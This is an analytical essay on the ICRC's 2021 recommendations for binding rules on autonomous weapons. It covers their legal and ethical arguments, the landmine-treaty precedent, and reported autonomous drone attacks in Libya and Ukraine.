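# The Red Cross's May 2021 call for binding rules on autonomous weapons

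## What the Red Cross recommended in May 2021 and what it expected

On 12 May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules on autonomous weapon systems. Once a person has activated them, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, a ban on those that target people, and limits on the rest. In a background paper issued with the recommendation, the ICRC (2021) named five ways it expected the weapons to develop if states agreed no limits. By then, governments had discussed the subject in Geneva for seven years without starting to negotiate a treaty.

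### The ICRC and the law of weapons

The ICRC was founded in 1863 and is based in Geneva. It visits prisoners of war, brings relief to people affected by armed conflict and helps to trace the missing. The *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) also list among its tasks working for the faithful application of international humanitarian law and preparing that law's development. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. It also protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture).

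Only states can adopt treaties, so the ICRC has to rely on drafting and persuasion. It wrote the first drafts of the Geneva Conventions in consultation with governments, and diplomatic conferences then amended and adopted them (ICRC 2017). Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021) observed that in recent decades states had adopted no international arms treaty without the ICRC's support and participation. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty and had reason to stress this, but independent analysts made similar remarks that week.

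The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. It consists of a framework and five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon or hazard, and any party may propose another. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone had used it, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The ICRC has this precedent in mind for autonomous weapons. The CCW had 128 parties in March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and formally since 2016 in a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them.

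### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the ICRC's definition, a person activates or launches an autonomous weapon, and its sensors then measure the surroundings. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals as things the sensors might measure. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, a generalised set of signs that stands in for the target, such as the shape, infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user has decided to activate the weapon but has not chosen the particular thing it hits, and may not know what that will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence, since even a pressure fuse under a road can do the matching.

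The ICRC reduced this to the question of whether a person chooses the specific target. The table gives the answer for each case in the ICRC's 2021 paper and for two that the ICRC placed outside the definition in 2025.

| Weapon or tool | How the specific target comes about | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence on warships and at bases | Sensors pick out an incoming missile, rocket or mortar round | Yes |
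| "Active protection" system on a tank | Sensors pick out an incoming munition | Yes |
| Loitering weapon in autonomous mode | The weapon waits in the air until it detects, say, a radar that fits its profile | Yes |
| Mine | Whoever or whatever comes along sets it off | Yes, crudely |
| Border sentry gun | Software selects a person; an operator must authorise the shot | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance | An operator picks the target; software steers the last stretch | No |
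| Targeting decision-support system | Software proposes targets; people decide whether to strike | No |

A weapon still meets the definition if a person only supervises it. The operator of a ship's air defence may be able to stop it, but it will fire if the operator does nothing. A sentry gun is harder to classify, because its software has already selected a human being and it falls outside the definition only because the operator must authorise the shot. The ICRC thought little separated such weapons from autonomous ones. A software upgrade, or "even just a change of doctrine", would let many remote-controlled systems apply force by themselves, and companies had already offered autonomous versions of sentry guns. The test also sets no minimum for how much thought an operator must give each choice, so an operator who approves every proposal within a second still appears to count as choosing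 the target.

The ICRC's definition is deliberately broad. In a paper for a 2016 expert meeting in Geneva, the ICRC (2016) argued that a definition covering existing weapons lets states examine what makes some of them acceptable before they judge new ones. Britain's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, reserved the word "autonomous" in its 2017 doctrine for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Nothing in the table comes near that standard, so the ministry could declare in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a critical survey of competing definitions, Lundgren and Wood (2026) suspect that the ministry chose its wording to permit that declaration. A later British doctrine softened the definition.

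They also criticize the ICRC's definition, which they group with the US Defense Department's very similar one. They object that, read literally, it includes attack dogs and excludes broken weapons, and that it is too broad for most practical purposes. Their version keeps the core, adds "machine-based" and "if properly functioning", and serves as a base on which a regulator builds narrower categories, for instance by type of target. The ICRC's recommendations already work much like this, since the definition determines which weapons are discussed and the rules then sort them by predictability and by target.

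### The three recommendations

The ICRC put its advice to states in three parts:

1. **Unpredictable autonomous weapons.** States should expressly rule these out, "notably because of their indiscriminate effects". The best means would be a prohibition on autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. **Anti-personnel autonomous weapons.** States should rule out the use of autonomous weapons to target human beings, on ethical grounds and to uphold the legal protection of civilians and combatants hors de combat. The best means would be a prohibition on those "designed or used to apply force against persons".
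3. **All other autonomous weapons.** States should regulate their design and use, including through a combination of:
   - limits on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature (objects that are military in themselves, like a missile, a military radar or a warship);
   - limits on how long, over how wide an area and on what scale an army may use them, partly so that people can exercise judgement and control over "a specific attack";
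   - limits on situations of use, such as allowing only those where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
   - rules on how people and the weapon work together, above all so that a person can supervise it effectively and can step in or switch it off in time.

The phrase "designed or used" means that the second ban would also cover an anti-vehicle weapon that an army turned on infantry. An autonomous weapon that attacks a tank with its crew inside belongs under the third recommendation. *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, the speech with which Peter Maurer launched the position as ICRC president, gives tanks as an example of a target that the rules might allow. The third recommendation is the loosest because it introduces its limits on targets and situations with "such as", which makes them examples that states could combine in many ways. The first recommendation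 sets no threshold for "sufficiently". The ICRC acknowledged that the wording was imprecise when it wrote that it looked forward to elaborating with states what exactly would fall under each rule.

In its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC still urges the same two prohibitions, with restrictions on other autonomous weapons, and states explicitly that it does not aim to ban them all.

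In 2021 the ICRC mainly changed the form of its request. It had first voiced concern publicly in 2011, and from 2015 it had asked states for internationally agreed limits, but it left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practices. In 2016 it described three possible approaches: stronger national legal reviews of new weapons, a definition of the problematic weapons with limits attached, and agreed parameters of human control. It leaned towards the third. Three years later the ICRC (2019) reviewed the options then before the Group of Governmental Experts, including a legally binding instrument, a political declaration and a code of conduct, and did not choose between them. It argued that they all needed the same groundwork on human control. By May 2021 it was "convinced" that the limits should be new binding rules, complemented by declarations and guidance.

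The ICRC's 2021 recommendations were also stronger in substance. In 2019 it had said only that public conscience "may demand" limits or prohibitions on some types of autonomous weapons, such as anti-personnel systems. In 2021 it recommended prohibiting anti-personnel systems.

### The weapons of 2021 and the five expected trends

The ICRC's background paper describes armies as fairly cautious in their use of autonomous weapons. They generally aimed the weapons at military objects: projectiles, aircraft, naval vessels, radars, tanks and other military vehicles. Most of the weapons spent only short periods in autonomous mode, and many stayed fixed in one place. Most operated only where there were no civilians, or where barriers, warning signs or exclusion zones kept civilians out. Almost all had a human operator who watched in real time and could step in. To the ICRC's knowledge, landmines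 were the only anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use.

In the paper, the ICRC qualifies its baseline with "generally", "the majority" and "to the ICRC's knowledge", and gives no count of weapons to support it. The baseline is an informed organisation's summary of practice, much of which armies keep secret. A UN panel had already described a possible exception in March 2021, reporting that forces in Libya used autonomous loitering munitions against retreating fighters in 2020.

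The ICRC expected this restraint to weaken because autonomy offers military advantages. Advocates of the weapons named four: faster targeting, closing off an area without posting soldiers there, attacking when the enemy has jammed communications, and fielding more uncrewed systems than an army has operators for. Each gives a commander a reason to loosen one of the existing limits. Pressure also came from within the US military. Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* reported that in January 2021 General John Murray, head of the US Army's Futures Command, had doubted whether any human could keep up with a drone swarm.

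From "current trends in military interest and investments" the ICRC inferred that, without internationally agreed limits, future autonomous weapons might show five features:

1. **More reliance on artificial intelligence and machine learning.** The ICRC feared "unpredictability by design". If people cannot follow how the software works, or if it changes its targeting parameters during use, neither the lawyer who reviews the weapon nor the commander who uses it can reasonably judge whether it is lawful.
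2. **Use against people and a greater variety of objects.** Civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers could then trigger a strike. Ordinary vehicles raise a related problem, since an army may use one today and abandon it tomorrow. Maurer imagined a weapon whose sensors mistake civilian buses for troop transports and which goes on to strike every bus over a wide area.
3. **More mobility, over wider areas and longer periods, with multiple strikes.** The longer and farther a weapon operates, the likelier it becomes that the facts have changed since the user judged the attack lawful.
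4. **Use in cities and towns.** Here civilians would be most at risk, either because they or their property match a profile or because they are close to something that does.
5. **Use without effective supervision, timely intervention or deactivation.** Users would fail to notice that circumstances had changed, or would notice too late to stop the attack. It would also become harder to hold anyone to account for the harm.

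The ICRC also warned of a risk that autonomous weapons in general would escalate conflicts. It linked this risk to speed, and Maurer explained in his speech that there may be no time, or no means, to switch a weapon off "before it is too late". The paper gives no scenario for this danger and describes it in less detail than any other harm on its list.

The Red Cross also expected the trends to extend beyond rich armies and saw them in the spread of weapons among both states and non-state armed groups.

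The list is a modest forecast. The ICRC wrote only that these trends "may" occur if states do not agree on limits, so a treaty that halted one of them would not have proved the forecast wrong. The list gives no dates, probabilities or quantities, so later events can show whether practice moved in the expected direction, but not whether it moved faster or slower than the ICRC thought. Some of the five items were also easier to predict than others. Anyone following military technology in 2021 could have predicted more machine learning. Autonomous attacks on people, or in towns, are a harder test of the forecast because they would break with the practice the ICRC had just described.

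### First reactions

Campaigners were pleased. Human Rights Watch thought the decision might mark a turning point, though its headline overstated the proposal by saying the ICRC backed a "killer robot ban", when the ICRC had proposed two partial bans. It identified the main obstacle as Russia and the United States, which had repeatedly blocked the opening of negotiations and called regulation "premature". *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, gave the proposal's structure as much weight as the call for new law. It welcomed the pairing of prohibitions with regulation as a sign of emerging consensus, and pointed to a similar division in an opinion from the French defence ministry's ethics committee.

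Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, told Defense One that the announcement was "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC's stance had greatly affected the earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, expected many states to follow the ICRC's lead. He said that if the recommendations gained support, debate would turn to what their terms meant, beginning with "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

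## The arguments for the two bans and the limits

All three of the ICRC's recommendations start from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Each also needs further premises, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

### Unpredictable weapons

The ICRC builds the case for this ban on a rule of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined:

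1. The law forbids weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the law requires.
2. A user who cannot foresee what will trigger a strike can neither direct the weapon nor limit its effects.
3. Some autonomous weapons would leave their users in that position even in normal use.
4. Those weapons are therefore indiscriminate, and a treaty should prohibit them expressly.

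Part of the unpredictability comes from the surroundings. A weapon that strikes vehicles of a certain shape may work as its designers intended, but the user does not know which vehicles will drive past. Every autonomous weapon has some of this uncertainty, which grows with the size of the area, the time the weapon is active and the amount of traffic. A commander can reduce it by choosing an emptier place or a shorter time.

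Machine learning adds uncertainty that remains wherever the weapon is used. A trained image classifier labels an image using millions of numerical weights, and an engineer cannot simply read the weights to find out which features produced the label. Some software could also keep changing during use. The ICRC says complex swarms are another source of unpredictability. Drones that react to one another may behave in ways nobody designed, and a commander could only estimate the probabilities of what they might do.

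The ICRC's view of machine learning has hardened. In 2021 it wrote that machine learning could make a weapon's functioning opaque. By October 2025 it listed weapons that incorporate machine learning among those "likely to exhibit" unpredictable effects, which could bring a large share of new weapons that use image recognition under the ban. When the ICRC reissued the paper in December 2025, it added a more careful summary, which says that opacity "potentially renders" weapons "indiscriminate by nature". The body of the paper still states without qualification that opacity makes a weapon indiscriminate.

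The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, partly supplied the missing threshold for "sufficiently" with draft treaty language. A weapon would be lawful only if its user could understand, predict and explain how it will function in any normal or expected circumstances, especially what will trigger it, and could also predict and limit its effects. The user would need "a reasonable degree of certainty". This standard isn't numerical, but the law of war has long relied on similar ones. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage, and no treaty specifies how many deaths that is. As a result, two governments can apply the same words to the same weapon and disagree.

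The ICRC accepts that existing law, which bans indiscriminate weapons, already covers the worst cases. It argues that a new ban would not be redundant, because a treaty would settle which autonomous weapons those are. States disagree about whether that justifies a treaty. On this reading, the ban would mostly clarify the law, but it would also require users to be able to explain a weapon's effects, whereas the existing rule covers only directing a weapon and limiting its effects.

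The extra requirement of explanation is the part of the proposal most open to objection, because testing might show that a weapon is reliable even if nobody can explain how it works. Suppose an army runs a classifier through a hundred thousand trials and finds that it mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank once in ten thousand. A commander could predict the classifier's effects quite well, even though nobody can explain its decisions. Gunners likewise know how widely their shells scatter but cannot say why a particular one lands long.

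The ICRC has several answers. Enemies hack, spoof and deceive sensors, and weapons interact in unforeseen ways, so an error rate measured in testing may not hold in war. A weapon that learns in use makes its own test results obsolete and needs a new legal review. Investigators also need explanations after a strike, to establish why the weapon hit a particular bus and who should be held responsible. These points are strong against weapons that learn in the field, but for software that stays fixed, the first mainly shows that armies should test under hostile conditions. Military lawyers are still debating whether an AI process with an inexplicable outcome can count as discriminating, which is the first of ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), published at the US military academy at West Point.

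### The legal argument against targeting people

The law protects people in war according to their actions and condition, much of which sensors cannot detect. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base for personal gain keeps his protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he takes part in the hostilities. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle can produce much the same sensor reading as one about to raise it. The ICRC uses these cases to support its central premise that a target profile written in advance cannot contain the context on which protection depends.

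Its other premise is that a fighter can become protected within seconds, through a wound or a gesture of surrender, after the user has judged the situation and activated the weapon. The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A significant risk still leaves room for lawful uses, so the proposed ban would go further than existing law. The ICRC acknowledges this and points out that states have restricted other weapons that the general rules did not forbid outright.

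Using an autonomous weapon against a trench line in a district that civilians have fled avoids the risk to them, but the soldiers in the trench can still be wounded or surrender. An artillery shell does not recognise surrender either, but the ICRC's October 2025 paper suggests that an autonomous weapon differs because it selects the wounded soldier himself as its target. A swarm could go on selecting survivors until none were left, and the law prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which is known as denial of quarter. The ICRC says only that such use "may" break this rule, depending on the circumstances. A single munition that strikes an occupied trench once differs little from a shell.

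Better software is a more serious threat to the argument. The ICRC argues that context "can only be reliably assessed by humans", which is partly a claim about technology and may not stay true. If a program could recognise surrender as well as an infantry soldier does, the ICRC would have to rely on its reading of the law. Treaties place some duties expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC holds that those people cannot delegate the judgement to a machine.

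The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) added two reasons from outside the battlefield, which apply however well the software interprets gestures. Police forces might adopt anti-personnel autonomous weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also acquire them.

### Would machines do better than soldiers?

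Supporters of autonomous weapons often claim that they would comply with the law better than people do, because machines do not panic, tire or want revenge, while frightened soldiers make lethal mistakes. The ICRC replied in 2021 that people wage the war either way, so the comparison should be between people using ordinary weapons on targets they choose and people using autonomous weapons on targets they do not specifically choose. It added that autonomous weapons make it even harder for commanders to foresee the effects of an attack.

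The correction is right about who bears the legal duties, but it doesn't settle the factual dispute. In an invented example, soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fire on 3 cars in every 1,000, and an autonomous gun wrongly fires on 1. Fewer civilians die with the gun, even though its users chose none of the cars. Only measurement could show whether real weapons perform like that, and the ICRC cites no error rates for either side of its comparison.

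A better reply is the ICRC's observation, elsewhere in the same paper, that limits on autonomous weapons do not stop armies from using new technology to improve precision. The software that would have fired an autonomous gun could instead warn a soldier or block a shot, while a person still chose the target. The autonomous gun should therefore be compared with a soldier who has the same software. The case made by supporters of autonomous weapons is strongest where jamming cuts off the operator or events move too fast for an operator to respond.

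The ICRC argues that the legal duty to take precautions may require an attacker to pass over an autonomous weapon if another feasible weapon would let a person step in and spare civilians. The same duty would favour an autonomous weapon that demonstrably harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rule out that choice in advance, so it needs a justification beyond error rates.

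### The ethical argument

The ICRC argues that only people have moral agency, however sophisticated machines become. On this view, a decision to kill is morally responsible, and recognises the dignity of the person killed, only if a human being has deliberated about it. When a match between sensor data and a profile triggers the strike, nobody has deliberated about that person. The ICRC calls this "death by algorithm". It adds that a soldier may decline to shoot even where the law permits it, and that this chance of restraint is lost when no human makes the decision.

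The step about deliberation is doubtful. A commander deliberates before activating the weapon, and the ICRC insisted in October 2025 that the decision to attack "is always made by a human". This is in tension with its 2021 statement that these weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with machine processes. One can reconcile the two by requiring someone to deliberate about each individual and not just about the attack. But an officer who shells a trench does not consider the individuals in it, and the ICRC is not asking for a ban on artillery. A defender of the argument has to say that singling people out because their bodies match a profile is a distinct wrong. According to the ICRC, most people agree that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies. That is evidence of a widely shared intuition, but it does not explain why targeting people by profile is so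 much worse than shelling them without considering them individually.

The difficulty is clearer with crewed vehicles. A footnote in the ICRC's 2021 paper quotes an earlier report, which conceded that the same ethical concerns could arise over "inhabited military targets". The ICRC replied that the concerns are "most acute" when a weapon targets people directly. It is hard to see what difference this makes to a tank crew, who are also killed by a weapon triggered by a sensor match, without anyone having deliberated about them.

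The legal argument better supports the ICRC's line between targeting people and targeting objects. A tank remains a military objective as long as it works, while an infantryman can stop being a lawful target within seconds by surrendering. The 2024 draft language follows this distinction. It would ban weapons that react to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The ban would not cover weapons whose target profile describes a tank, even if the tank has a crew inside.

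### The landmine precedent

The phrase about presence, proximity and contact comes from landmine law, which the ICRC cites as its precedent for excluding weapons that their victims trigger. States first tried to manage mines with restrictions, agreeing a protocol in 1980 and strengthening it in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could stay live. Most states judged these rules insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned them in the 1997 Ottawa Convention, but anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. The ICRC wants the same division for autonomous weapons.

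The land mine treaty has been a weaker precedent since 2025. In March of that year, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended withdrawal because security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated", according to ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty*. The three Baltic states left the treaty on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty had 166 parties before these five countries left. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, described this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start making mines again.

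Ukraine instead declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. The other parties rejected the suspension. They also recorded their "regret" at the five withdrawals, wording that New Zealand and four Latin American countries thought too weak. The United States had never joined the treaty, but the Biden administration had limited where the country could use mines. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, lifted those geographic limits in December 2025.

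Despite these events, the mine ban still shows that states can write a workable ban that depends on whether a person triggers the weapon, and the great majority of its parties have stayed in it. But the exits weaken the idea that such a ban holds once members feel threatened. They are a particular problem for the case for rules on autonomous weapons, because a minefield closes off ground without soldiers, and in 2021 the ICRC itself compared that advantage with one that advocates claim for autonomous weapons. A government that wants mines back on its border for this reason might well want sentry guns that fire by themselves.

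The number of people killed and injured still supports the original ban. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest toll since 2020, and links it to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The withdrawals cannot have caused much of that toll, since the earliest took effect five days before the year ended.

In its legal paper of October 2025, the ICRC conceded that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their adversaries do. It was more hopeful about bans adopted before a weapon reached the battlefield, on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995, because no army had to give up anything it relied on. These bans are a better model for the anti-personnel ban than the mine treaty, but only while armies do not yet field the weapons. The ICRC warned in October that the "window of opportunity"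 was closing. In the December reissue, it replaced that sentence with a warning that emerging patterns "may become difficult to reverse", which no longer implies that the patterns lie in the future.

### The limits on other weapons

For autonomous weapons that are predictable and aimed at objects, the ICRC bases its argument for limits on the commander's duty to judge an attack beforehand. It treats every strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander must therefore be satisfied, at activation, that every strike the weapon might make over its whole area and period of operation would be lawful. Commanders can do this only if there are few possibilities to consider, so the limits are meant to keep the number small.

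The ICRC admits that views differ on what counts as one attack. If a whole operation counted as one attack, a commander could weigh its total military gain against its total civilian harm, and a single wrongful strike would matter less. The ICRC would allow commanders to consider the wider military advantage only when strikes belong together, as when loitering weapons hit the radars of one air-defence system.

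A simple sum shows what the limits do. Imagine a loitering weapon that hunts a type of military lorry in an area where some civilian lorries look similar:

expected false matches = civilian lookalikes per km² × area in km² × false-match rate

The false-match rate is the share of lookalikes that the weapon wrongly takes for its target. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Lookalikes per km² | Area (km²) | False-match rate | Expected false matches |
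|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 0.2 | 10 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Town | 20 | 10 | 5% | 10 |
| Town, more distinctive target | 20 | 10 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Town, smaller area | 20 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| Open country, distinctive target, smaller area | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.001 |

The same weapon with the same software produces a hundred times as many false matches in the town. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false match is roughly one in ten in open country, while in the town at least one is practically certain. But real errors may well come in clusters, because software that misreads one model of lorry will tend to misread every lorry of that model. An army could therefore run many missions without a false match before one goes disastrously wrong.

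Each kind of limit changes a different part of the sum:

- **Targets.** Restricting the weapon to military objectives by nature lowers the false-match rate, since few civilian objects resemble a tank or a warship. It also deals with an error that the sum leaves out. A weapon may correctly recognise a bus that soldiers were using an hour ago, although the bus is civilian again.
- **Duration, area and scale.** A smaller area contains fewer lookalikes. Time matters because traffic moves: if a fresh set of vehicles passes through the town each hour, three hours of hunting turn 10 expected false matches into 30. A cap on the number of strikes leaves the matches as they are but limits how many of them kill.
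- **Situation.** Keeping the weapon out of the town takes the density of lookalikes from 20 to 0.2. It also protects bystanders who happen to be near a genuine target.
- **Supervision.** An operator who catches four false matches in five cuts 10 wrongful strikes to 2. If the weapon fires a second after the match, the operator will catch almost none.

The calculation also ties the limits to the ban on unpredictable weapons. A commander can do it only if the false-match rate is known and constant, and the rate becomes unknown if a weapon changes its own targeting during use. The limits also face the problem of thresholds. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. The town clearly fails this test, but lawyers could long disagree about whether a one-in-ten chance in open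 country also fails it.

The strictest limit concerns the situations of use, and in its plainest form it allows autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. That seems to forbid a city from using automatic interceptors against incoming missiles. The ICRC's 2021 paper partly resolves this by counting an air exclusion zone as a place from which an army can legitimately keep civilians, although debris may still fall on the people below. The ICRC has also changed its wording. In a 2024 submission, it asked for limits that "avoid concentrations of civilians", which would permit use near a few scattered farms, but in October 2025 it returned to situations where civilians are absent.

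The ICRC has somewhat relaxed its position on supervision. In 2021 it wanted rules to ensure that a person could supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Since 2024 it has asked for this "to the maximum extent feasible". Weapons that nobody can recall would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them and, as a back-up, a component that runs out, such as a battery. This change would allow weapons that operate under jamming, an ability that is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. It also means accepting that some of these weapons will strike when nobody can intervene, which makes the limits that apply before launch more important.

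Over the same years, the ICRC has become firmer about restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. In 2021 it gave this restriction as an example of a possible limit. By August 2026 it was asking states to add only two provisions to the experts' draft, this restriction and the ban on targeting people. An army that accepted the restriction could not use autonomous weapons against requisitioned lorries or a hotel full of troops, even when these were lawful targets, but it could still attack them with weapons for which a person picks the target.

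## Battlefield use compared with the five expected trends

### Libya and the Kargu-2

The best-known report of an autonomous attack on people predates the ICRC's paper. In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government went on the offensive around Tripoli and drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, the Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops (United Nations, 2021). It described the drones as uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

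The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a human target by itself. The word "or" leaves unclear which attacks came from piloted aircraft, and a weapon programmed to work without a link was not necessarily used that way. A single footnote covers the whole passage on how foreign arms changed the war. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, the panel's own work and social media commentary, so outside readers cannot trace the sentence about the Kargu-2 to a witness or wreckage.

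It is also uncertain whether anyone died. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said this was unclear, but that the panel implied soldiers had died. James Vincent of The Verge took the panel's words "suffered significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops, but in the panel's text the phrase follows a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems and appears to refer to them. Vincent's article, which Rešlová includes in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, quotes Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London. McDonald accepts that an army could use the Kargu-2 autonomously and adds, "But we don't necessarily know if it was."

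On 12 May 2021 the ICRC wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody was using anti-personnel autonomous weapons other than landmines. The panel's report was dated 8 March, but the press took it up only at the end of May. The report casts doubt on the ICRC's statement without refuting it. The Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, advertised machine-learning software that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", and the weapon was already in a war zone. Whether an anti-personnel autonomous weapon was "in use" therefore depended on a setting that the ICRC could not check. In August 2021 the ICRC still told the experts in Geneva that its proposed bans were in line with current military practice.

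### Jamming and terminal guidance

In Ukraine the main pressure towards autonomy comes from radio jamming, one of the four military reasons for autonomy that the ICRC listed in 2021. It works in stages:

1. The operator of an ordinary attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio.
2. The enemy jams those frequencies. The link is weakest near the target, because the drone is then far from its operator, close to the jammer and often low enough for trees or buildings to block the signal.
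3. Terminal guidance deals with this by letting the operator mark a target while the picture is still clear. Software then follows the marked object in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.
4. If the enemy jams a wider area, the link may fail before the operator has found anything to mark. A drone that depends on radio can then attack only if its software can search for a target.

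Terminal guidance can therefore lead to autonomous targeting without anyone setting out to build it. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, so jamming doesn't make that step inevitable. But the cable limits where a drone can go, and each drone still needs an operator.

By early 2026 both sides had drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in September, in *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), that artificial intelligence helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. In a Radio Svoboda report by Martyshchenko and a colleague, whose headline translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator",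 a Ukrainian described software that spots a target a kilometre away and steers towards it, although "you may not even see this target" yourself. If operators cannot see the target that the software has marked, they are making less of a choice by accepting it than they would by picking out a tank on a screen.

The available figures give little indication of how much the software helps. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026 by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, includes a photo caption that attributes nearly 30% of aerial kills to interceptor drones and gives their success rates as "as high as 95% with AI assistance". The caption cites no source. It also gives no rate for interceptors without the software, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 95% comes from the guidance and how much from good pilots or slow targets. The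 rate covers attacks on other aircraft, not strikes on vehicles or trenches. The outlet does not say how many AI-guided drones Ukraine fields. Such a total would help in assessing the ICRC's forecast only if it separated drones that follow a marked target from drones that search for their own.

### Drones reported to choose their own targets

Two incidents in Ukraine go beyond terminal guidance, and the evidence for them differs a good deal in quality.

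The earlier attack took place near Bakhmut in about 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who now runs a drone start-up, told New Scientist in 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions and attacked with no human oversight. Smith explains in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the drones switched to an onboard mode in which they searched for targets inside a defined area and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck".

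If this is accurate, the ICRC's 2021 baseline no longer holds, because an army has used an autonomous weapon other than a mine against people. Since the drones attacked everything they saw, whether the attack was lawful would depend entirely on who was in the area. But the account surfaced two years after the event, and it comes from a man who makes drones and has an interest in their reputation. UNITED24 Media called his statements the only evidence that soldiers had died in this way. It also reported that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. However, the same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons.

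There is far more physical evidence for the second incident. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, hit a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people, as Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times. According to The Insider's summary of the investigation, operators directed the drone to that petrol station and software chose a target on the final stretch. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. In the wreckage, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer suited to image recognition. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they could also read the recognition software because it was unencrypted.

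This is the best-documented case so far. Its main weakness is its reliance on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage, because Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. The software also shows what the drone could recognise, but it is weaker evidence of whether an operator still had a working link in the last seconds.

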